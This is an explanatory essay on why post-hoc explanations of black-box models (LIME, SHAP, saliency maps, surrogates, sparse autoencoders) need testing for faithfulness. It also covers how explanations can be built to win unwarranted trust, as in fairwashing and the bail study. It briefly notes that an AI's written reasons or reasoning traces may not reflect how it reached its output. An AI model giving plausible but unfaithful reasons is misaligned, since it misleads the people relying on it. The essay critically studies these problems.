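# Why explanations of black-box AI models must be evaluated before they are trusted

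## What counts as an explanation of a black-box model, and what is it for?

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is the field of research that tries to show people why an AI system produced a particular output. It exists because much of machine learning produces models that nobody can follow from input to output. A developer trains such a model on past examples, checks how often it is right on new ones, and uses it to score loans or read medical scans, without being able to explain how it reached any one result.

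Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, defines a black-box model as either a function too complicated for any person to comprehend or a function that its owner keeps secret. A lender's model might combine a thousand decision trees, or it might be a simple formula that the lender treats as a trade secret. The difference hardly matters to a rejected applicant, who sees only the application and the refusal.

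The best explanation of a simple model is the model itself, as Lundberg and Lee (2017) write in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. A black box cannot be inspected this way, so people turn to a post-hoc explanation, which is an account of the output that a separate method, or the model itself, gives afterward.

### One loan refusal, explained several ways

Suppose a bank's model scores applicants, and the bank lends to anyone who reaches 60 points. One applicant earns £30,000 a year, has missed two payments and has held the same job for six years. The applicant scores 55, so the bank refuses the loan. The average applicant earns £40,000, has missed one payment, has held the same job for four years and scores 65.

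The commonest kind of explanation is a feature attribution, which gives each input feature a number for its share in the output. One well-known method, LIME, comes from Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, and it works by experimenting on the model. A program makes thousands of altered copies of the application, runs each through the black box and records the scores. It gives the most weight to the copies that most resemble the real application, then fits a small linear model (a weighted sum of a few features) to the results. Formally, LIME looks for the simple model *g* that minimises

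L(f, g, π) + Ω(g)

where *f* is the black box, π measures closeness to the case in hand, L is the error *g* makes in imitating *f* near that case, and Ω is a penalty for complexity. The weights in *g* are the explanation. *Machine Learning approach for Credit Scoring* (2020) applied LIME to a credit model and got a list of features with the contribution of each to one prediction. The method assumes that even a very crooked function is roughly straight over a small enough patch. Where that assumption fails, Ribeiro and colleagues concede, there may be no faithful linear explanation to find.

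SHAP, the method that Lundberg and Lee introduced, starts from the average score and divides up the gap between that average and this applicant's score, here 10 points. If the model is a plain weighted sum and its features are independent, the share of feature *i* is its weight times the applicant's distance from the average:

φᵢ = wᵢ(xᵢ − E[xᵢ])

Suppose the bank's model adds one point per £1,000 of income, subtracts four per missed payment and adds two per year in the job. Then income contributes −10 points, missed payments −4 and years in the job +4, which sum to −10, as they should.

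A real black box is rarely so tidy, because features interact. Imagine a model that deducts 12 points only from people who have both a low income and missed payments, and compare such a person with someone who has neither. Switch to the low income first and nothing happens until the missed payments come in, so they take all the blame. In the other order, income takes it. SHAP averages over every possible order and charges six points to each. In general,

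φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ f(S with i) − f(S) ]

where M is the number of features, the sum runs over every set S of the other features, and f(S) is the score to expect from knowing only the features in S. The fraction is the proportion of orderings in which exactly the features in S come before *i*. The number of sets doubles with every added feature, so in practice the software estimates these values.

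This way of averaging needs a justification because an attribution has many unknown numbers and only one output to match, as Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI*. Any three numbers that sum to −10 would fit the loan case. Lundberg and Lee proved that only one additive attribution meets three conditions: the shares add up to the output, an absent feature gets zero, and a feature's share never falls when the model changes so that the feature contributes more. But *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019) describes several attributions that all rest on the same theory and differ in, among other things, what they count as a feature's absence. If we compare the applicant with somebody on £35,000 instead of with the average, income's share drops from 10 points to 5, even though the model is the same.

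For images, the attribution is usually a saliency map, a heatmap over the pixels. If the bank's model also read a scanned payslip, the map might highlight the box for monthly pay. Rudin objects that such a map shows which part of the image matters but not what the network does with it. Some methods plot only the size of the effect, so the map would highlight the pay box whether the figure helped or hurt the applicant.

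A surrogate model is a simple model that imitates the black box and stands in for it. For the bank, it might be a single rule that refuses anyone who earns under £35,000 and has missed a payment. Developers judge a surrogate by its fidelity, meaning how often it gives the same output as the black box.

Counterfactual explanations describe a change in the facts that would have changed the decision. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, give the example of a person who was refused a loan on an income of £30,000 but would have got it on £45,000. In the bank's case, £5,000 more in income would have been enough, as would two and a half more years in the job or a clean payment record. The method looks for the smallest change that flips the outcome, but Wachter and colleagues recommend offering several changes, because the person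 may be unable to make the smallest one.

Finally, a language model can write out reasons for a decision. The bank's chatbot might tell the applicant that the income looks low for the amount requested and that the payment history raises concerns. If a language model made the decision itself, it may also have produced a reasoning trace, which is text written before the answer that people often read as a record of how the model reached it. Written reasons are the easiest of these explanations to read, but unlike SHAP's numbers, they do not have to add up to the score.

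### Faithful, plausible, useful

Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation describes what the model computed. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation seems to a person. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, insisted on the difference because so much research had blurred it. Their example is a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge takes for the model's reasoning. They argue that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome in this case. A third property, usefulness, is how much an explanation improves what its user does.

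An explanation can have any one of these qualities without the other two. Suppose the bank sends the applicant a printout of all thousand decision trees with the applicant's path marked through each. The printout is faithful, but hardly anyone could read it, let alone find it convincing or act on it. Or suppose the applicant's postcode lowered their score, but the chatbot writes that their income was too low. This explanation is plausible but unfaithful, and it doesn't help the applicant, who believes it, takes a second job, applies again, and is refused again.

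An explanation can be useful without being faithful to the model's reasoning. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a heatmap over a text that highlights random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. The highlights reflect nothing in the model's reasoning, but people make better decisions with them because the odd-looking ones warn them off bad outputs. At the bank, a loan officer who saw the form's reference number and date stamp highlighted as the grounds for a refusal would not believe it, would check the application by hand, and might catch a mistake. Any correlation between how good the explanations look and how often the model is right will produce this benefit, so better decisions by users do not show that the explanations were faithful. Users' opinions do not show it either because, as Jacovi and Goldberg note, anyone who understood the model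 well enough to judge would not have needed the explanation.

They also argue that faithfulness is a matter of degree. Any explanation shorter than the model must leave something out, and they call a strictly faithful explanation a "unicorn". Rudin goes further and argues that, since a completely faithful explanation would be the model itself, any other explanation must be wrong somewhere.

Plausibility and faithfulness can also go together. *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2024) reports a positive correlation between them in language models' written explanations on two tasks. However, another language model, GPT-4o, judged plausibility, and the paper urges caution because the sample was small. Even a well-established correlation would not show whether a particular applicant's letter is faithful.

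### What people want explanations for

An explanation's usefulness depends on who is asking for it. The loan officer has to decide whether to accept the model's output, a developer wants to find faults in the model, and an auditor wants to know whether it treats some groups worse than others. Wachter and colleagues, who write about European data-protection law, list three aims for the applicant: to understand the decision, to have grounds for challenging it, and to learn what to change to get a better one next time. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) adds other purposes that human explanations serve, including teaching, assigning blame and persuading. Persuasion is a problematic purpose because an explanation can persuade people whether or not the model was right.

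An explanation that serves one of these purposes may fail another. Ribeiro and colleagues tested a text classifier that distinguished Christian from atheist newsgroup posts with 94% accuracy on test data. LIME's output showed that the classifier depended on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with Christianity or atheism. A developer needs that kind of list, but a similar one can mislead a loan applicant. SHAP attributes only a 4-point deduction to the applicant's missed payments, because the average applicant has missed one too. But if the bank's records are wrong and the applicant never missed a payment, correcting them raises the score by 8 points to 63, which is enough to get the loan. An applicant who wants to contest the refusal needs that counterfactual and could easily overlook the 4-point attribution.

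The auditor complains instead that a counterfactual such as "£5,000 more in income would have been enough" can be true for one applicant even if the model also marks people down for their postcode.

### Trust, reliance and the argument to test

People often say that the point of explaining a model is to build trust in it. Trust is a belief that a system will perform well, and over-trust is more trust than the system merits. Reliance is acting on the system's output. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the difference with a bank customer, who may distrust an adviser but follow the advice as the best option available, or trust the adviser in general but reject one recommendation. *Trust and Reliance in XAI* (2022) argues that trust, as an attitude, needs to be measured with questionnaires, and reliance, as a behaviour, by observation. The choice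 of measure affects results, as the survey *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI* (2023) found several studies in which people's reports did not match their actions.

Relying more on a system is an improvement only when the system is right. Over-reliance means accepting wrong outputs, under-reliance means rejecting right ones, and appropriate reliance means accepting right outputs and rejecting wrong ones. For example, if a model is right on 80 of 100 loan applications and a loan officer accepts all 100 outputs, the officer has exercised no judgement and has accepted 20 wrong outputs along with the 80 right ones.

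Agreement is also a poor measure because, as *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) points out, it combines people who followed the system with people who would have reached the same answer alone. Schemmer and colleagues therefore ask participants to decide both before and after seeing the AI's advice. They count only cases where the person and the AI disagreed at the start, and compute how often people switch to correct advice and how often they keep their own answer when the advice is incorrect. Few studies so far measure appropriate reliance through behaviour. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) found 22 studies that met their criteria among 729 search results going back to 2018.

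Taking explanations at face value is risky because they make people trust a model more, and therefore rely on it more, even when no one has checked whether the explanations are true.

The evidence linking explainability to trust is modest. Atf and Lewis (2025), in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, pooled 90 studies, mostly of systems other than generative AI, and found a correlation of about 0.20 between the two, or about 4% of the variation in trust. The link between reliance and following an AI's advice looks stronger. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants' self-reported reliance on an AI system correlated at 0.425 with how far they followed its advice, or about 18% of the variation. People who used the AI's explanations more also reported more reliance, while people who used the underlying evidence reported less. These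 correlations do not show what caused what.

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) tested written explanations in two comparisons and found that they raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 and 3.8 percentage points. But when the advice was wrong, participants overrode it 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% of the time with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The overall gain therefore doesn't show that the explanations helped people tell good advice from bad. People may also scrutinize an AI's reasoning less when they agree with its conclusion, according to earlier work cited in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026). A loan officer already inclined to refuse an application might therefore check the AI's reasons for refusing it less closely.

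Ribeiro and colleagues, early advocates of explanation, argued that explanations help to win people's trust and let them make good use of a model, provided that the explanations are both intelligible and faithful to the model. An applicant can tell whether a refusal letter is intelligible by reading it, but somebody has to test it against the model to find out whether it is faithful.

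## Can an explanation look right and say nothing about the model?

Explanations are hard to test because there is usually no independent record of what the model used. If a saliency map highlights the beak in a photograph of a bird, nobody can look up whether the network relied on the beak. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) got around this by replacing the model's learned weights with random values and checking whether the map changed. If the map stays the same after everything the model learned has been erased, it did not describe what the model had learned.

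### Breaking the model on purpose

The models in these tests were neural networks that classify images. Such a network processes the pixels in a series of layers. Each layer multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights and passes the results to the next layer, and the last layer produces a score for each possible label. Training adjusts the weights, so they contain everything the network has learned.

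In the first test, the researchers computed a saliency map for the trained network, replaced the weights of the top layer with random numbers and computed the map again. They then randomized the next layer down and continued until no trained weights remained. For Inception v3, a network trained on the photograph collection ImageNet, this took 17 steps. In a variant, they randomized one layer at a time and left the rest intact. They compared the maps by correlating their rankings of pixels by importance and by computing SSIM, a standard measure of how alike two images look.

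The second test randomizes the data. The researchers shuffled the labels of a training set, so that a handwritten 3 might be labeled 7, and trained a network until its answers matched the shuffled labels on more than 95% of the training images. It could do this only by memorizing them, and on new images it did no better than guessing. They then compared its maps with those of a network trained on the true labels. Adebayo and colleagues give a medical example. If someone assigned diagnoses to CT scans at random and the explanation stayed the same, it would not explain how scans relate to diagnoses.

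Some popular methods failed both tests.

| Method | What the map shows | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | How much a tiny change in each pixel would change the score | Passed |
| GradCAM | Which regions raise the score, judged from the last convolutional layer | Passed |
| Guided Backprop | The gradient, with negative values set to zero on the way back through the network | Failed |
| Guided GradCAM | GradCAM multiplied by Guided Backprop | Failed |
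| Integrated Gradients | Each pixel's difference from a blank image, times the average gradient along the way | Mixed |

In the first test, the Guided Backprop and Guided GradCAM maps stayed nearly the same no matter how much of the network the researchers destroyed. In the second, Guided Backprop's maps changed somewhat but still highlighted most of the digit, and a person could easily have taken them for sensible explanations.

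With Integrated Gradients, the outline of the bird remained visible after several rounds of randomization, and the ranking of pixels by the size of their effect stayed similar. But the signs were scrambled, so pixels that had counted toward "bird" were now about as likely to count against it. When the researchers included the signs, the correlation with the original map dropped to zero almost as soon as they had randomized the top layers. The outline persists because the method multiplies by the pixel values, so the map partly reproduces the photograph. For a simple weighted sum with random weights, the gradient produces white noise, while Integrated Gradients produces a noisy copy of the picture. The inventors of Integrated Gradients replied that their method passes if the test uses signed maps. That is a fair defence of the numbers, but it doesn't help a user whose heatmap shows only the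 size of each effect.

Adebayo and colleagues also compared the maps with the output of an edge detector, which marks sharp changes in brightness. An edge detector uses no model or training data, yet its output closely resembled the maps from Guided Backprop. The researchers attributed the similarity to the structure of image networks. Even in a one-layer network with random weights, all the units covering a uniform patch respond in the same way, while those at an edge respond differently, so edges stand out in the gradient. People expect an explanation of "bird" to show the bird's outline, so they find the map plausible even though it is not faithful to the model and nobody meant to deceive them.

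### Does failing the test condemn a method?

Yona and Greenfeld (2021) pointed out in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that the choice of images can determine the result. Many of these tests use MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits in which each image contains one digit on an empty background. A correct map for a trained network highlights the digit, but a map for a random network may highlight it too, because there is nothing else in the image. The two maps then match even if the method is working properly. ImageNet photographs may have the same problem, because they often show a single centred object.

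Yona and Greenfeld therefore designed tasks for which they knew what a correct map should show. In one, they combined two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, in a single image and trained a network to name only the item on a list that included espresso but not baboon. Guided Backprop highlighted only the espresso for the trained network, but both photographs for a random one. In another task, the network had to tell whole digits from digits missing their bottom half, and the map again changed with training. The plain gradient also passed, so they concluded that the test gives no reason to prefer either method.

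This refutes the idea that Guided Backprop never depends on the model. But on ordinary photographs, the maps did look the same with and without training, so someone using the method there still can't tell from the map whether the network has learned anything. Chaszczewicz (2023) similarly concludes in *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* that a failed test shows that, for some combinations of method and task, the network's architecture alone can produce something that looks like an explanation.

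How well a saliency method responds to randomization also depends on the model. Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues (2023), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors*, tested four methods on three object detectors, which are networks that draw a box around each object they find. They randomized the detectors and scored by eye how well the maps responded, using 15 detections. All four methods scored 7 with EfficientDet-D0 and 5 with SSD. With Faster R-CNN, Integrated Gradients scored 5 and Guided Backprop only 1. Guided Backprop did so well with EfficientDet-D0 because it discards negative values at a component called a ReLU, and this detector has none, so the method becomes the plain gradient.

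Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, found that another kind of test contradicts the randomization test. When they blurred the regions each map ranked highest and measured how far the model's score fell, Guided Backprop clearly beat the gradient methods that do better under randomization. They give two reasons for the conflict.

One problem with the randomization test is that noise does very well on it. Two maps of random static have nothing in common, so a program that ignored the model and printed fresh static each time would get a nearly perfect score. Gradients in deep networks look much like static, which inflates their scores.

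The other reason is that randomizing the top layers leaves much of the model intact. If the lower layers do not respond to the surface of a lake, no layer above them can make the output depend on the lake, and a faithful map should leave it blank both before and after randomization. Strong signals also tend to stay strong. A theorem in the paper implies that if one group of units is at least ten times as active as another group of the same size, the weaker group outweighs the stronger under random weights at most about 3% of the time. Some networks also have skip connections, which carry signals around a layer. When Binder and colleagues randomized one layer of such a network, its scores barely changed, so a faithful map should barely have changed either.

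They nonetheless accept that a change in the model's behaviour should show up in the explanation. They would use the test only to identify methods that don't respond to the model, never to rank those that do. This seems right, as long as the tester first checks that the randomization changed the model's output and that a correct map should look different afterward. A method that fails under those conditions is unfit for that model and task, but passing proves little because random noise would also pass.

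### The same test inside language models

Researchers have since applied the idea to a newer tool. As a language model processes a text, each of its layers represents every word as a long list of numbers called activations. Single numbers in the list rarely stand for one recognizable thing. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites the list as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary:

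x ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ

Here x is the list of activations, each d is a dictionary entry the autoencoder has learned, and almost all of the z's are zero for any given word. Researchers hope that each entry corresponds to a concept the model uses, such as legal terminology or DNA sequences. A dictionary may have tens of thousands of entries, so a language model writes a short description of each one from passages that activate it. Another model uses the description to predict which other passages activate the entry, and the accuracy of these predictions is the entry's interpretability score.

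In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia, a family of open language models with 70 million to about 7 billion parameters, and on copies with random weights. The random copies are useless at predicting text, but in many settings their autoencoders got interpretability scores close to those for the trained models, especially among the larger models.

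The scores fell to about chance only in a control experiment, in which a word got fresh random numbers every time it appeared. This suggests that the high scores come from consistent responses to individual words. Even a random network responds to the same word in roughly the same way each time, so an autoencoder can find an entry that responds to "Tuesday", and "the word Tuesday" is then an accurate description of it. Heap and colleagues found that entries from random networks mostly responded to one or a few specific words or word fragments. In trained models, entries from the later layers responded to a wider range, as entries for abstract concepts would. So the autoencoders had picked up something that came from training, but the standard score did not reflect it.

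Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, randomized the autoencoder instead of the language model. They began with artificial data built from 3,200 known directions, so they could check the autoencoders' results against the truth, which is rarely possible. All four autoencoder designs reproduced the data fairly well, accounting for about 71% of its variance. But three of them recovered only 7–9% of the true directions, and the best recovered 43%. Many different sets of directions can reproduce the same data, so good reproduction is weak evidence that an autoencoder has found the right set.

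They then trained autoencoders on real language models, mainly Gemma-2-2B, keeping the dictionary entries close to their random starting values throughout. Interpretability scores were only slightly lower, at 0.87 against 0.90 for normal autoencoders. An editing test checked whether changing the entries could make the model answer that Paris is in Japan without also changing its answer about what language Parisians speak. The restricted autoencoders scored 0.73, against 0.72 for normal ones.

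Entries that stay "close to random" can still change in training. Each entry had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting value, and an entry at that limit has a learned component 0.6 times as long as the entry itself. Training the entries also improves the scores. When Korznikov and colleagues froze the entries completely, the share of variance that one design could reproduce fell from 0.85 to 0.58, and editing scores for another fell from above 0.7 to around 0.6. Both papers present their results as criticism of the scores, not of sparse autoencoders themselves, and recommend that researchers routinely report a random baseline next to the real result.

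### When two methods disagree

Someone who doubts one explanation can run a second method and compare the results. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and financial companies. Of the 25, 22 said they almost always use several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods conflict. One data scientist recalled a loan denial in which a bankruptcy was a reason for the refusal according to one method and a reason against it according to another.

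The interviewees cared less about the exact numbers than about which features came out on top, in what order and with what sign. Krishna and colleagues turned these concerns into measures. The simplest, feature agreement, is the share of the top *k* features that explanations A and B have in common:

agreement = |top-k(A) ∩ top-k(B)| / k

Stricter versions count a feature only if it has the same rank in both lists, or the same sign.

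The researchers compared six explanation methods on several models and four datasets. The methods agreed least on a network that sorts news articles by topic. For most pairs of methods, fewer than 10% of the 11 top-ranked words had the same rank in both lists. Agreement looked higher on COMPAS, a dataset of criminal defendants, partly because it has only seven features, so any two lists of five must share at least three. Even there, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the features in partly opposite orders for some defendants.

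For images, agreement between methods depended on whether they scored patches or single pixels. LIME and KernelSHAP, a general-purpose version of SHAP, scored patches, and their top patches agreed 95% of the time. Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the image, scored single pixels, and their rankings had a correlation of 0.001.

Explanation methods can disagree without any of them being wrong. In the loan example, the gradient of the bank's formula is its three weights: +1 per £1,000 of income, −4 per missed payment and +2 per year in the job. Missed payments come first and income last, and income has a plus sign because earning more raises the score. SHAP puts income first, at −10 points, because this applicant earns less than average. The two methods differ on the top feature and on the sign for income, but both are correct because the gradient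 describes the effect of a small change, while SHAP describes what separates this applicant from the average one.

The results on COMPAS show the same split. The gradient agreed well with SmoothGrad, its smoothed version, and Integrated Gradients agreed well with another method that multiplies the gradient by the feature's value. Agreement between the two groups was consistently poor. Some of the disagreement therefore comes from the groups using different definitions, and a user who knew which definition suited the task could ignore the other group. But disagreement tended to be at least as strong for neural networks as for simpler models, and Krishna and colleagues suspect that complex models give each method more ways to go wrong.

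Few practitioners choose between explanation methods on the basis of their definitions. Krishna and colleagues showed about two dozen researchers and industry practitioners pairs of explanations for the same COMPAS prediction and asked which they would rely on. In 68% of responses, participants said the explanations mostly or completely disagreed. In 86% of responses about how to resolve the conflict, they either used an arbitrary rule, such as going with a favourite method, or did not know what to do. Participants chose KernelSHAP 66.7% of the time. Some of them may have had good reasons, but a method's reputation is not evidence that it described this prediction correctly.

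Another response is to make the methods agree. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that different explanation methods give similar results, with developers able to adjust how much the methods disagree. This spares developers from choosing between conflicting explanations, but methods can agree without being faithful to the model. For example, Guided Backprop gives results fairly similar to those of an edge detector, which doesn't use the model at all. Chaszczewicz reports a related argument from earlier work, that judging a method by its agreement with another assumes that one of them is already close to the truth.

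### The limits of scores that add up

Lundberg and Lee's uniqueness proof, which may seem to set SHAP apart, requires, among other things, that the shares add up to the output. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) showed that this attractive property has a drawback.

Their theorem covers any method with two properties. The first is completeness, which requires the attributions φ to sum to the gap between this case and a baseline:

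Σ φⱼ = f(x) − E[f(X)]

The baseline X may be the whole training set or a single reference case, such as a black image. The second property, linearity, means that if a model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, each feature's attribution depends only on its own function. SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties.

A model with a single feature is enough to show the trouble. Let the baseline be x = 0, and compare two models:

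f(x) = x

g(x) = 3x − 2x²

Both f and g go from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1. Since x is the only feature, a complete method must give it a score of 1 in both models. But if x then rises slightly, from 1 to 1.1, the output of f rises to 1.1 while the output of g falls to 0.88. If x were something a loan applicant could change, an attribution of 1 would look like advice to increase it, and following that advice would harm the applicant under g.

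An attribution of zero can also mislead. The function x − x² equals 0 at both x = 0 and x = 1, so x gets a score of 0, even though any small increase from 1 lowers the output. Bilodeau and colleagues point to research on cancer trials that took Shapley values near zero to mean that certain eligibility rules had no effect on patients' overall results. Values near zero do not generally justify that conclusion.

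To state the theorem, they imagine a user who has two hypotheses about how the model behaves near a case, for example that the score rises with income or that it falls. The user sees only the attribution and must decide between them. Specificity is how reliably the user keeps the first hypothesis when it is true, and sensitivity is how reliably the user rejects it when the second is true. Both are worst-case figures over all the models in question. Somebody who ignores the attribution and tosses a coin gets a specificity of exactly 1 − sensitivity. The theorem says that, for any complete and linear method and any rule for interpreting it,

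specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

so the attribution cannot guarantee anything better than the coin.

The proof relies on the baseline, which makes the attribution depend on cases far from the one being explained. One can therefore leave a model unchanged near that case and change it elsewhere until the attribution equals any chosen number. As a result, a model whose output rises with income near that case can have the same attributions as one whose output falls, and no rule for reading those attributions can tell the two models apart.

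The theorem assumes that the feature can vary continuously around the case and that some of the baseline, even a single training example, lies outside the range of changes that interests the user. It also assumes that the models under consideration are flexible enough to bend in this way. Ordinary neural networks are flexible enough, unlike linear models.

Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments, because a worst-case result does not show that attributions fail for the models people actually train. They trained ten neural networks on each of eight standard datasets, including one about credit approval. To measure a feature's actual effect, they moved it up and down by as much as a tenth of its range and recorded the output. They then checked whether attributions could predict which direction would raise the output and if the model was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and Integrated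 Gradients did little better than guessing in almost every test. The gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME, which focus on inputs close to the one being explained, did much better on some of the tabular data. On images, every method performed close to guessing.

Attributions are still informative about linear models. SHAP's −10 for the applicant's income, divided by the £10,000 shortfall, gives one point per £1,000, which is the correct weight. The same division for g gives 1, which is the average slope between x = 0 and x = 1 but has the wrong sign at x = 1, where the slope is −1. The gradient gives the correct slope at that point and is always reliable for tiny changes, but it can mislead about bigger ones. Lowering x from 1 to 0.75 raises g, as the gradient suggests, to 1.125, but lowering x to 0.25 reduces g to about 0.63.

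Rankings have another problem when features carry nearly the same information. Suppose the bank records both annual income and monthly pay. A developer who trains the model twice may get one version that depends mainly on income and another, equally accurate, that depends mainly on pay. A faithful ranking puts income first for one version and pay first for the other, so it can't also be stable, which would require the same order for both. The only way to avoid this conflict is to rank the two features as tied, but then the ranking is not complete, because it doesn't order every pair. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete when features are correlated like this, and Lean, a program that checks proofs, has verified the argument. Yet 18 of the 25 data scientists whom Krishna and colleagues interviewed said they pay close attention to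 the order of the top features.

Despite these results, it is always possible to learn how a model responds to a change by making the change and running the model again. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend this approach and calculate how many runs it takes. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a model that reads X-rays is sensitive to ten pixels of a watermark. If the model's output cannot change too abruptly, about 20,000 runs would detect more than 90% of sensitive models, with no false alarms. The number of runs rises exponentially with the number of features varied together, so the method soon becomes impractical for whole images. But a loan officer who wants to know whether £5,000 more in income would have changed the bank's decision needs only one run.

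## Can explanations be built to win trust that a model does not deserve?

Whoever supplies an explanation can often choose which one to show, and may prefer one that hides what the model does. In *How do I fool you?*, Lakkaraju and Bastani (2020) tested whether such an explanation can win the trust of people who know the subject. They built a model that most law students would reject, then showed some students explanations that made it look acceptable.

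### Perfect fidelity, wrong feature

The explanations in this research are surrogate models, and Lakkaraju and Bastani define their fidelity as

fidelity = 1 − L(E, B)

where B is the black box, E is the explanation and L(E, B) is the average error E makes in imitating B. If every disagreement counts as one error, L is the share of cases on which the two differ. A short rule that matches the bank's decision for 97 of every 100 applicants has an L of 0.03 and a fidelity of 97%.

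The formula compares outputs only, so an explanation can score well even if it uses different features from the model. To prove that it can score perfectly, Lakkaraju and Bastani imagine data with two features, a permitted one, x₁, and a forbidden one, x₂, that are always equal. The model uses the forbidden feature and the explanation uses the permitted one:

B = 1 if x₂ ≥ 0, otherwise 0

E = 1 if x₁ ≥ 0, otherwise 0

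Since x₁ = x₂ in every case, the model B and the explanation E always agree. L is therefore 0 and fidelity is 100%, even though E leaves out the only feature B uses.

Suppose the bank refuses everyone from one postcode. In its records, everyone in that postcode rents and everyone elsewhere owns a home. The rule "refuse renters" then reproduces every decision the bank has made. But a tenant who believes the rule, buys a flat in the same postcode and applies again will get another refusal. The fidelity score does not reflect this error because the records contain no homeowners from that postcode. The rule also hides from applicants that the bank judges them by where they live, which they would need to know to challenge it.

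Real features rarely match so exactly, and a further theorem covers the ordinary case. It says that a misleading explanation exists whenever

L(E, B) + 2ε_R + ε_A ≤ ε₊

Here E is the best available explanation, whatever features it uses. An acceptable model includes the features people want and omits the forbidden ones, and ε_R is how often the best acceptable model disagrees with the black box. ε_A is the extra error from explaining that acceptable model without the forbidden features, and ε₊ is the most error users will tolerate. ε_R counts twice because the proof goes from the black box to the acceptable model and back. If L(E, B), ε_R and ε_A are each 1%, the left side comes to 4%, so users who accept 95% fidelity can end up with a misleading explanation. This only requires permitted features that largely predict the forbidden one, as a person's postcode often predicts their race.

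Fidelity is also an average over everyone in the data. If a minority makes up 2% of applicants, an explanation that is wrong about every member of that minority can still have a fidelity of 98%.

### The bail experiment

After an arrest in the United States, a judge decides whether the defendant goes free until the trial. Lakkaraju and Bastani used records of about 32,000 defendants released on bail, each with 37 features. They first asked 47 law students which features a model should use to predict whether a defendant would flee or commit another crime. The students objected most to using race and gender, and most wanted the model to consider previous jail time and previous failures to appear in court.

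The researchers then built a model that did the opposite, using race and gender and ignoring the two features the students wanted. Its predictions were correct for 83% of the defendants held back for testing. Although the researchers call it a black box, it was a readable set of if-then rules, so they could show it to some students and ask what they thought of the model itself. They also produced three explanations of it by controlling which features a rule-writing program could use.

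In the main experiment, 41 of the students each saw either the real rules or one of the explanations. The researchers asked the students whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it.

| What the student saw | Race and gender | Jail and court record | Fidelity | Would deploy the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The real rules | Included | Left out | 100% | 9.1% |
| Explanation | Included | Included | 98.9% | 10% |
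| Explanation | Left out | Left out | 97.3% | 70% |
| Explanation | Left out | Included | 98.2% | 88% |

Fidelity hardly varied, so it cannot account for the differences in trust. Trust depended on whether the explanation mentioned race and gender, and the students mostly gave this as their reason. They distrusted the model about as much when the explanation included race and gender as when they saw the real rules, so simply having an explanation did not raise trust.

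Each group had only about ten people, and 9.1% is one person in eleven. The gap between 9.1% and 88% is still very unlikely to be chance, but the gap between 70% and 88% amounts to one or two students. The experiment is therefore good evidence that leaving out race and gender raised trust, but little evidence that adding the jail and court record raised it further. The participants were also students answering a hypothetical question, not judges who would have to use the model.

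All the participants had read a warning that the explanations showed only correlations, not what caused the model's outputs. The warning was clearly not enough, because most of those who saw no mention of race or gender trusted the model anyway. The study cannot show whether the warning made anyone more careful, since every group received it.

Letting people ask questions looked more promising. Six students who had not taken part in the main experiment could query the model through a program, for example by asking how it treated defendants of different races. Only one of them trusted the model. Six people is a very small sample, but the result makes sense because a student who can ask about race does not depend on someone else to mention it. This protection disappears if the model's owner decides which questions the program will answer.

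In *Fairwashing* (2019), Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues gave that name to passing off an unfair model as one that respects ethical values. They searched for simple lists of rules that imitated unfair models and found some that had high fidelity but were considerably less unfair. A regulator who checked such a list for discrimination could underestimate how much the model discriminates. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues showed in *Fooling LIME and SHAP* that a model's owner can also make the attribution methods that auditors use give misleading results. Researchers are trying out defences, including one in *Unfooling Perturbation-Based Post Hoc Explainers* (2023).

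### Misleading people with accurate facts

The bail explanations described rules the model did not follow, but an explanation can also mislead when every statement in it is true. Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026), in *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*, built a model that predicts whether law graduates will pass the bar exam. It predicts that every Black man will fail and that everyone else will pass. Because most candidates pass, the model has an impressive-sounding accuracy of 93.7%, but predicting a pass for everyone would be right 94.8% of the time.

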